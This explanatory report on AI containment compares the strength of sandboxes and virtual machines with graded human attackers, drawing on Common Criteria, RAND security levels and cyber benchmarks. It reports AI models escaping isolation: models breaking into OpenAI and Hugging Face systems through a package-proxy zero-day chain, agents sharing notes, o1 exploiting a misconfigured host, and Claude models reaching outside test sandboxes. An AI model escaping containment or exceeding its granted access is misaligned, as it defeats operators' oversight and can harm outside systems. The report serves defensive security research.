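# Calibrating AI containment against human attackers of known skill

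## Containment and the case for comparing AI with human attackers

AI containment means keeping a running AI model from reaching systems, data or networks that its operators have not given it access to. The subject began as speculation about machines smarter than people, and is now part of ordinary laboratory work. A company that trains a model able to break into computers must run it many times, in training and in tests, before anyone knows the limits of its skill, and someone has to decide how strongly to isolate it. One proposal is to determine what level of human attacker the model matches and what level the isolation can withstand, and to require that the second exceed the first by some margin.

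A decision about containment has already gone wrong at least once. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models taking an internal test of hacking skill got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the hacking ability that OpenAI's safety framework labels critical.

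### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Engineers usually call the enclosure a sandbox. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes sandboxes as environments that limit a model's access to outside systems and data, so that evaluators can watch it work without real-world harm. Sandboxes range from one restricted program on a laptop to a cluster of machines with no outside network connection. Each relies on an isolation setup, the particular combination of software, hardware, network limits and configuration that either contains the model or fails to.

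The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program can open a file or send a message over the network only through the kernel, which checks whether the program has permission. Whoever controls the kernel more or less controls the machine. An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to give an attacker something they want, such as control of the kernel. Security engineers call a flaw a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not know about it, so installing every available patch does not protect against it.

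A container gives a set of processes their own restricted view of files, the network and other processes. The host machine's kernel enforces the restriction, and all containers on the machine share that kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine and controls its access to the real hardware.

An attacker in a container who finds one exploitable flaw in the shared kernel may be able to escape to the host. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the attacker control only of the virtual machine's own kernel, and escaping takes a further exploit against the hypervisor or the simulated disks and network cards. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, made this case in a talk reported by The Stack, a technology news site. He said that virtual machines do not make escape impossible but do make the chain of exploits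 substantially harder. Hypervisors also typically have a smaller attack surface than kernels, meaning fewer places where an outsider's input reaches code. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, gives this as the reason containers are generally considered the weaker form of isolation.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that standard containers are generally not a strong security boundary on their own, according to the summary of its guidance in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). The Centre's minimum is a hypervisor, with containers inside it as a further layer that removes privileges the program does not need. Much open-source software for AI agents still runs in plain containers, for speed and compatibility.

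The hypervisor is only part of the setup, though. OpenAI's models escaped without breaking their virtual machines. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green traces their route to a chain of zero-days in a proxy for downloading software packages, the one network service they had permission to use.

Testers commonly measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which a contestant proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues, uses this format to test whether a model can escape a container. Each of its 18 tasks places a model in a container with a deliberately planted weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the flag is in the virtual machine's file system, outside the container. A model that submits the correct flag has escaped the container, but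 the virtual machine still confines it.

### Two measurements and a common unit

A human anchor is a measured or estimated human performance that fixes a point on a scale. It can do two jobs here.

One is to grade the model's attack skill. Marchand and colleagues rated their tasks from 1 to 5 by the time that a security professional with experience of container escapes would probably need. A model that solves the tasks at levels 1 and 2 is therefore doing, very roughly, what such a professional does in under half an hour. (The ratings are estimates by one expert, checked against two others, rather than timings of people at work.)

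A laboratory can also grade the isolation by giving human attackers of known skill a fixed starting position and a fixed amount of time, and recording who gets out. An attacker grade here is a level of human attacker defined by skill, time, knowledge, access and resources. A setup's containment strength is the highest grade it withstands under stated conditions.

An engineer can learn little about a sandbox's security from a model's score on escape tests, or about the model's ability from the sandbox's security record. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of sandbox software, explains that SandboxEscapeBench measures what an agent can do with an existing vulnerability, while properties of the sandbox software limit how many vulnerabilities exist and how easily an attacker can reach them. A model that exploits every planted flaw may still find none in a particular setup, and a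 setup's patching record, however good, cannot be compared directly with the model's score. People can take the model's tests and also attack the setup, so both results can be stated in terms of human attackers.

The reasoning that joins the two measurements has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model attacks about as well as humans of grade G.
2. The isolation setup withstands humans of grades above G.
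3. The model's attempts on the setup resemble those humans' attempts in number, access and method.
4. Therefore the setup will probably hold against the model.

Evidence on premise 1 comes from ratings of attack tasks by how long they take people, escape benchmarks, and contests that models enter alongside human competitors and professional testers. Uplift trials, which measure how much AI help improves a person's results, bear on it less directly because they grade a person and a model working together. Evidence on premise 2 comes from tests in which people attack an isolation setup. One escape by an attacker of the stated grade refutes the premise, but a failure to escape supports it only in proportion to the attacker's skill and effort.

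Premise 3 is easy to leave unstated, and the containment failures of 2026 bear on it more than on the other premises. The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, twenty attempts by a team of testers would produce an escape about 2% of the time, while five thousand attempts by copies of a model would produce one more than 99% of the time. Copies of one model probably fail in similar ways, so the true figure for them would be lower, but the gap is wide enough that even a large correction would not close it.

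Human attackers and models also differ in access. Many human attackers start outside a system and have to work their way in, whereas a model starts inside, with its operators' permission to run code. Testing the outer defences therefore can't replace testing from the model's starting point. Differences in method are harder to define. OpenAI found that agents meant to work separately had left one another notes and shared their discoveries, and a hired tester working alone for a week is a poor approximation of that.

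Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about deployment is no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Applied to this argument, that rule means good data on premises 1 and 2 cannot make up for missing evidence on premise 3. The margin between grades cannot fully make up for it either. The margin allows for errors in grading the model or the setup, but it is unclear how many grades five thousand attempts are worth. Safety-critical industries call a full argument of this kind, with evidence for each step, a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as an aspiration for AI rather than something the company can already produce.

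### From the AI box to the 2017 guidelines

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) recounts the early debate over whether containment could work at all. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge held that confinement was impractical in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, suggested that the human guard was a weak point. Researchers who did propose defences, such as strict limits on what the AI could communicate, generally assumed a superintelligence that could use any theoretically possible exploit. On that assumption, the isolation has to be as strong as anyone can make it, so there is nothing to calibrate.

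Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy had already asked in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) whether less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk from artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human range. Their 2017 guidelines sorted measures into three levels, largely by the cost that developers would accept:

- Light containment is simple and convenient. It includes virtual machines, network firewalls and software sandboxes.
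- Medium containment adds costs that leave a project's total within the same order of magnitude, such as specialised hardware or independent supervision in real time.
- Heavy containment requires strong theoretical reason to believe that nothing can get around it. One example is to limit the AI's output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order.

By this sorting, the cloud virtual machines and blocked internet connections in use at OpenAI in 2026 were light containment.

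The guidelines covered seven subproblems, including human factors and tripwires that shut a system down at signs of trouble. Babcock and colleagues wanted layers of dissimilar barriers, so that one flaw would not compromise the whole. They considered the simplest answer, physically disconnecting the system from the internet, insufficient because it does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from the AI inside.

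They called for upper and lower bounds on how well AIs at different levels of intelligence can find particular kinds of security flaw, which is close to the measurement that premise 1 needs. They also searched public records of software flaws and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws within the previous two years. They thought it was probably feasible to find and fix every flaw easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to think that this would stop something smarter. If they were right, human testing can show at most that a setup would withstand the best human attackers.

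### Reasons for an anchor now

There was no model to grade in 2017, but Marchand and colleagues cite a case from 2024 in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured service on the host machine during a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise and used it to read protected files.

An engineer cannot work out from a benchmark percentage what a barrier must withstand. A score of 50% depends on which tasks the designers chose and on the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. Singh and colleagues observe that a benchmark supports comparison on a narrow property but cannot by itself establish safety in deployment or behaviour outside its protocol. Marchand and colleagues similarly warn that their own results do not give the likelihood of a break-out from a defended production system. A perfect score is even less informative. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic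 model, solved every SandboxEscapeBench task at least once within about two months of the benchmark's publication, and the benchmark could then show only that the model's skill was somewhere above the hardest task.

Security engineers already plan against attackers of specified skill levels. RAND, an American research organisation, grades attacking operations from amateurs up to the top-priority efforts of leading states, and defines levels of protection to match. If a laboratory could accurately say that its model attacks as well as a competent professional given a week, it would know which existing security advice to start from.

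The alternative to using human testers is to have the model itself attack the isolation. OpenAI did this after its July failure. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that OpenAI's strongest models, acting as testers, escaped hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. This approach avoids most of the problems with premises 1 and 3, and a laboratory that can use it seems to have little reason to rely on human testers alone. But the model has to run somewhere while it attacks, and a model that stops early makes a setup look stronger than it is. In the tests by Marchand and colleagues, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its token budget in 92% of its failed attempts. A laboratory may also need a setup ready before the model that could test it exists, and human testers are available in the meantime.

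### Ability and inclination

All of this concerns a model's ability to escape if it tried. AISI found that advanced models reliably escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so", and SandboxEscapeBench gives each model the objective of escaping. Measuring inclination, or whether a model would try to escape unasked, takes a different experiment.

In an Anthropic study, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate by up to 96%. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so the rates don't predict behavior in ordinary use. Escaping the weakened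 sandboxes also required little skill. But the results show that a model can cross a boundary during routine work without being told to escape.

The chance of a deliberate escape is the chance that the model tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it does. Comparing the model with human attackers helps estimate only the second factor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) treats the damage a failure could do as a component of risk separate from its likelihood. A cautious assessment of isolation assumes a determined attacker and sets the first factor to one, as Marchand and colleagues do, because whether a model tries depends on circumstances that are hard to foresee. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced their conduct largely to cheating on tests and to persistence at tasks that looked impossible.

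Some containment failures involve no attempt to escape. OpenAI describes a CTF run by Irregular, an outside testing partner, in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic reported on incidents in its own cyber evaluations and found none in which Claude had deliberately tried to leave its test environment. Grading attackers by skill does not help with an opening that takes no skill to use, so someone has to check the configuration.

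## Grading human attackers by skill, time and resources

An attacker grade needs a definition before anyone can say that a model matches it or that a sandbox withstands it. Security engineers have already done much of this work. Common Criteria is an international standard that testing laboratories use to evaluate products such as smart cards and operating systems, and it includes a method for scoring the effort an attack takes. RAND's scheme grades whole attacking operations by their people, time and money. Both deal with human attackers, and any scale that covers both AI models and people will probably borrow from them.

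### Scoring an attack under Common Criteria

Evaluators work from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a manual in which "attack potential" means roughly the effort needed to create an attack and make it work. To calculate it, they judge the attack on five factors, look up the points for each and add them up.

| Factor | What it covers | Points |
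|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | General knowledge of the type of product and of attack methods | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
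| Knowledge of the product | Design information about this particular product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Access to the target that the attack needs | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Hardware and software for the attack | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The expertise levels are relative to the kind of product under attack. A proficient person is familiar with that kind of product's security behavior. An expert also knows its algorithms and protocols, the classical attacks on it and the techniques for devising new ones. Several proficient people still count only as proficient, and "multiple experts" applies only if different steps of the attack need experts from strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Product knowledge counts as restricted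 if the developer shares it only under a non-disclosure agreement, and as critical if only a few individuals have it.

The window of opportunity is rated easy if the attacker needs access for less than a day, moderate for less than a month, and difficult for a month or more. For hardware, the rating also depends on how many samples the attacker needs. A further level, "none", means the target is not available long enough for the attack to succeed, and it carries no points because the attack is ruled out. A model in a sandbox has close to unlimited access to its surroundings, so this factor would add little to the difficulty of an escape unless the operators watched the sandbox closely or rebuilt it often.

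The total puts the attack in a band, and the bands correspond to five levels of vulnerability analysis, VAN.1 to VAN.5. A product passes VAN.1 or VAN.2 if it resists attackers with Basic attack potential. VAN.3 requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, VAN.4 to Moderate and VAN.5 to High. The evaluator's own search for flaws also becomes more thorough, from a review of public information at VAN.1 to a methodical analysis of the design at VAN.4 and VAN.5.

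| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still pass if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

It is easy to misjudge a product's resistance by one band. If an attack in the Moderate band works, the product does not resist Moderate attackers, and its developer can claim resistance to Enhanced-Basic ones at most. The manual gives the example of a product that aims for VAN.5 and falls to an attack worth 21 points. That attack is in the High band, so the product fails VAN.5, and its resistance is only Moderate.

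For a worked example, take an expert attacking a hypervisor whose source code anyone can read. Finding a flaw and building an exploit take nearly three months. Using the exploit then takes a few hours of access from inside a virtual machine, and an ordinary computer is enough. In the order of the table, the points are

10 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 17,

which is Moderate. The hypervisor can still pass VAN.3, but not VAN.4.

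If the attacker does the same work in a week, the time score drops from 10 to 1 and the total drops to 8, which is Basic. The hypervisor then fails every level, although its code is unchanged. If the work still takes three months but the source code is available only under a non-disclosure agreement, knowledge adds 3 points. This raises the total to 20, which is High, and the hypervisor can pass VAN.4.

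Elapsed time counts for up to 19 of a possible 57 points, more than any other factor. The factors can also substitute for one another, since expertise or better tools can save time. According to the manual, attack tools that need little expertise sometimes circulate freely. A capable AI model would presumably have a similar effect, reducing both the time and the expertise an attack needs at once.

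The numbers are approximate. According to the manual, they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjustment for a particular technology. Evaluators often estimate the effort of an attack instead of carrying it out in full. The basic model leaves out attacks that rely on luck, and several flaws that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together. That warning is relevant to sandboxes, because OpenAI's models got out in July 2026 through a chain of flaws. The manual's own example is also slightly inconsistent. In it, a layman guesses a numeric passcode in about 42 hours on average. The attack scores 1 point, which the manual classes as below Basic, although the Basic band starts at 0. A difference of a point or two between attacks probably shouldn't matter much, even if it puts them in different bands.

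The attack potential score includes no points for motivation. The manual treats motivation as a sign of how likely an attack is, what the target is worth and how much an attacker will spend, but it is hard to derive a probability of attack from it except at the extremes. The score therefore measures only ability, as a comparison between a model and human attackers must also do.

### RAND's operational capacities

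RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is about the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and with their help defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes an attacking operation by an approximate upper limit on what it can use.

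| Grade | People and expertise | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources and less expertise | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access |
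| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure, and access developed over decades |

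The grade applies to the operation, not the group behind it. An attack by a capable group of hackers counts as OC2 if it is untargeted or low-priority. RAND estimates that the top nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they give the highest priority.

RAND describes the grades as thresholds along a continuum, each including the capacities of those below it. The steps are uneven, with the budget ceiling rising tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. A rule such as "keep the isolation one grade above the model" would therefore require far more at some points on the scale than at others.

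Five security levels match the five grades. An SL1 system can likely thwart OC1 operations, an SL2 system most OC2 operations, an SL3 system OC3 operations and an SL4 system most OC4 operations. RAND defines SL5 more weakly, as a system that someone could plausibly claim thwarts most OC5 operations.

To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Each vector has a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds another 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. The score applies to a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If the vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the scorers assume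 that the company has that defence. These six vectors give an idea of the spread:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having zero-days available at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Exploiting incorrect configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
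| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Placing a candidate in the organisation's staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The row for incorrect configuration is almost flat. An amateur has a fair chance of finding a mistake to exploit, and a leading state's chance is not much better, presumably because success depends mainly on whether one exists. The zero-day rows rise steeply, so grade predicts an attacker's chances much better for zero-days.

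RAND assigned each measure against an attack vector to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. Protection against individual zero-days therefore starts at SL2, protection against zero-days at scale at SL3, and protection against planted staff at SL4. RAND then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping layers of defence.

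The threshold is fairly favorable to the attacker, because a vector that scores 1 may still succeed one time in five. That may be tolerable for rare, expensive burglaries, but it is harder to accept for a model that can easily try again. RAND warns that its scores are for single operations.

RAND's scores also mix ability with willingness. They estimate the chance that the target has the weakness, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker decides to go ahead given the cost and risk. Military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5, presumably in part because attackers would be reluctant to try it. The scores may therefore understate what an attacker could do if it didn't care about the consequences, which matters for containment arguments because they assume a determined attacker.

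### Where the experts agreed

The feasibility scores are judgements, which RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Their views were much closer on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5. They differed little on ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws or using stolen passwords, but much more on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Access to zero-days at scale was an exception among the digital vectors, and the experts' views on it differed widely.

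A lack of public evidence probably explains part of the gap. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Testing is unlikely to fill it either. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposes quarterly attack exercises led by American intelligence and military agencies, using state techniques that commercial penetration testers cannot replicate. If Nevo is right, a laboratory can hire people to test a sandbox against the lower grades of attacker, but has to rely on expert opinion for the highest.

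OC3 puts insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, in the same grade as a criminal group with ten professionals and a million dollars. RAND groups them because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes the measures for both. This grouping works for planning a security budget, but it is odd as a description of an attacker because each OC3 score represents whichever actor in the grade is most capable of that particular attack. The OC3 column therefore combines the insider's access with the criminal group's tools, though no single attacker need have both.

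A confined model is somewhere between the two, with an insider's starting position and possibly the technical skill of the criminal group. But it has no obvious equivalent of several abilities that set the higher grades apart. Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text counts eight). Six of the nine depend on physical force, physical access or influence over people and organisations: evading physical access controls, penetrating hardware security, armed break-in, military takeover, planting staff and putting pressure on the organisation. A model could match a state operation at finding software flaws and still be unable to do most of these things, so "OC4" would be a misleading label for it.

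### Extensions in 2026

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scheme to the insights behind a model, meaning the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are harder to guard than the model's weights because they are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. The paper keeps the five operational capacities unchanged but defines a new set of security levels for insights. Six of the 44 attack vectors it lists are new, including shoulder surfing and coaxing information from staff. According to the paper, an organisation might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the likelier target.

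The same grade of attacker can call for different protective measures, depending on what needs protection. A laboratory could therefore, in principle, keep the attacker grades and write a separate set of measures for sandboxes. It could also use the method of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who asked 20 experts to judge how feasible each attack was and how adequate the defences were, then calculated "gap scores" between the two to find levels that were too weak or too strong. A containment margin is a similar quantity, although their scores are based entirely on opinion.

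*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top security level, SL5. It sets requirements for a laboratory that wants to withstand RAND's OC5 adversary, which has 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft, version 0.1, adds to NIST SP 800-53, an existing American catalogue of security controls. It concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware, so that laboratories will have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The central design is a network with no outside connections. Smaller enclaves inside the network hold the model weights, and a physical limit on outgoing data makes the weights hard to remove even if other defences fail.

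Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against it to overlap substantially with defences against states, but their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. A laboratory that met the draft would have strong outer defences but would still need evidence about how well its sandbox contains a model. The draft does place experiments run by AI models in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, which keeps them away from the most sensitive systems.

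Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo also criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, since SL2 does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders.

### Experience, certificates and contest rankings

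A laboratory that wants to hire attackers of a known grade has to judge them from their CVs, because attackers for hire aren't graded by OC level. CVs list years of experience, certificates and perhaps contest results. RAND's definitions refer to experience but give no number of years, and Common Criteria defines expertise by what a person knows about a type of product. Neither scheme includes data on how well any of these markers predicts success in an attack, so a laboratory can justify using a marker only by what it records about the person.

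Years of experience are probably the weakest of the three. They may predict that someone will be methodical and know the common mistakes, but security is a broad profession. Someone who has spent fifteen years testing websites may be an expert on websites but barely proficient, in the Common Criteria sense, against a hypervisor.

A certificate shows that the holder reached a fixed standard on a known syllabus at a certain date. How well it predicts skill in a real attack depends on the exam. A timed practical, in which candidates must break into a set of machines, is much closer to the real task than a written test of knowledge. Even a practical exam shows only a minimum level of skill, because it does not separate people who barely passed from people who could have done far more. It also uses machines that the examiners know can be broken into, so it provides little evidence of whether someone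 could find a flaw nobody has found before.

Contest rankings are better at separating people near the top. A high place in capture-the-flag contests is good evidence of speed and technical skill on short problems with planted solutions, and is probably a good predictor of results in similar contests. It is weaker evidence of how someone would do over months of work on a hardened target that may have no exploitable flaw. A rank can also belong to a team rather than a person, and may partly reflect how many contests the team enters. Still, contests, unlike careers, can let people and models compete under similar conditions.

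For testing a sandbox, a record of finding serious flaws in the same kind of software is probably worth more than any of these, and it comes closest to what Common Criteria means by an expert. SandboxEscapeBench's ratings likewise assume experience of container escapes. Even so, a marker of individual skill covers only one column of RAND's table. A champion with three months and a copy of the source code is a different grade of attacker from one with only an afternoon.

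### One ladder or several factors

RAND's grades rank all attackers on a single scale. A profile instead records each factor separately, without adding them up. Common Criteria permits both. A security specification can require the product to resist attackers with Moderate potential, or it can describe the attackers factor by factor, for instance as experts in the technology with access to specialised equipment.

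RAND's argument for ranking attackers in levels is mainly practical. Companies and policymakers want to tie increasing security requirements to a model's capabilities, which requires ranked levels. Without shared levels, organisations can reach wildly different ideas of what robust security takes, and outsiders have trouble telling which is right. Ranking also means that a setup that withstands OC3 by definition withstands OC1 and OC2, and it lets people count the levels between a model and its sandbox.

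The trouble is that attackers don't line up so neatly. The expert in the worked example, with three months and public information, needed 17 points. An expert who knows the product's most closely held secrets and finishes within a day, with unlimited access and standard equipment, also needs 17:

0 + 6 + 11 + 0 + 0 = 17.

Both attacks are rated Moderate, but better secrecy would help only against the attacker who relies on secret information. Rebuilding the system every week would do little against an attacker who needs only a day.

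Suppose a laboratory has good evidence that its sandbox withstands attackers with profile *b*, a list of scores *b*₁ to *b*₅ for the five factors. That evidence also covers an attacker with profile *a* if *a*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every factor *i*. If *a* is higher on one factor and lower on another, the evidence doesn't show whether the sandbox would withstand that attacker, even if the two totals are equal. This rule is a simplification, since factors can partly replace one another. Common Criteria avoids the problem by having evaluators consider every attack scenario they can identify, so a VAN level is not a claim about one team of testers. A laboratory that hires one team for two weeks has tested something close to a single profile, so a grade on an ordered scale would overstate its evidence.

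A profile suits a confined model better for the same reason. The model may combine high expertise and an insider's access with no physical abilities, and you can't tell from a single number which of these makes it dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar problem even at the top level, where the building requirements depend on whether the main concern is theft alone or also sabotage and autonomous AI. But many comparisons between profiles have no answer. With five factors and no agreed weights, two competent reviewers can disagree about whether there is any margin between a given model and a given sandbox.

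Decisions about isolation will probably need a ladder, because someone has to choose between a small number of setups. It is still better to record the profile first, since a laboratory can work out the band from the five scores but not the reverse. It will need the scores when a new model turns out to be much faster than its human testers but no more expert.

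## Rating attack tasks by how long they take people

Time counts the most of any factor in a Common Criteria score and is the easiest to measure. A task's human-time rating is how long a person of stated skill takes, or would probably take, to complete it. If a model regularly solves tasks that take an experienced professional three hours, that gives a rough idea of which human attackers to compare it with.

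The rating is based on how long a task takes people, not how long a model works on it. In *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 tasks from CTF contests, the hardest task took the fastest human team about 25 hours, while GPT-4o spent less than three hours on a set of guided attempts at all 40.

### Contest clocks, timed professionals and estimates

Cybench's human times are first-solve times from the original contests, which measure how long it took until the first team submitted the correct flag. These times take almost no effort to collect, and they come from skilled people who were trying to win.

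First-solve times also reflect only the fastest team. Suppose teams' solve times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The fastest of 100 teams will then typically be about 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the median, or nearly six times as fast. A task with a first-solve time of 20 minutes would take the median team almost two hours.

Contest times are also hard to interpret because contestants usually work in teams and may tackle problems in parallel or one after another (Peters, 2025, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*). If five people spend an hour on a task together, the recorded time is one hour instead of five. If a team leaves a task until last, the recorded time includes the hours it spent on the other tasks. First-solve times therefore probably understate typical human time on most tasks, but could overstate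 it on a few of the longest.

Understating human times is worse for containment than overstating them, because a laboratory that mistakes a champion team's 20 minutes for an ordinary professional's will think its model is weaker than it is. There is also no single correct choice of whom to time. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Palisade Research recalculated AI performance on one contest's tasks, counting different percentiles of the human teams as experts, and the human time that the AI could match changed with the percentile.

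An alternative is to pay professionals to do the tasks and time them. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it has done this for over a third of the tasks in its "narrow" suite, which tests individual skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Professionals are closer to the attackers a laboratory would hire to test a sandbox. But usually only a few attempt each task, and AISI acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower than the ones it timed. People who give up also have no completion time, so averaging only those who finish underestimates how long a task takes when many fail.

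Prior knowledge of the target also affects how long a task takes. METR, a research non-profit, rated 170 software tasks by how long they take people who know the field but have no context for the particular task. Someone who already knew the software would be faster. These ratings therefore make a model look stronger than a comparison with well-informed attackers would, though this errs on the side of caution.

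AISI uses experts' estimates for the rest of its tasks, and says these could be too high or too low. SandboxEscapeBench's difficulty ratings are also estimates. Estimates are quick, and they may be the only practical option for a task that would take weeks. But the direction of their errors is unpredictable, so a laboratory can't correct for them without timing at least some of the tasks.

### Skill labels and difficulty scores

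AISI also sorts its narrow tasks into tiers without using hours, according to the kind of person who could do them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI describes a technical non-expert as someone like a data analyst, with some technical skill but limited security knowledge. Expert tasks typically require deep knowledge of security.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. About a year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives slightly later results, from a suite of 95 tasks:

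| Model | Average pass rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Mythos Preview's two results differ by more than four points, so the gap between it and GPT-5.5 probably means little. The lowest tier no longer separates leading models because, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, all of them have fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

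A label like "expert" describes only what a person would need to know to do a task, though it sounds like an attacker grade, and it can be assigned without timing anyone. An expert might finish one such task in a few hours and need a week for another. Converting the labels into years of experience wouldn't help much, for the same reasons that years are a poor guide to a tester's skill. Labels based on knowledge may also exaggerate how hard a task is for a model, because the model may have learned in training what a person learns slowly, such as the details of an obscure protocol.

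The testing company Irregular builds its hardest tasks using SOLVE, its own framework for rating difficulty. These tasks require advanced or expert-level skill and involve finding flaws and developing exploits for them from start to finish. In such a scheme, experts judge difficulty from features of the task, as Common Criteria evaluators do for attacks, so they can rate a task before any person or model has tried it. The score's accuracy depends on the choice of features, and the score may be too high or too low for a model whose strengths and weaknesses differ from people's.

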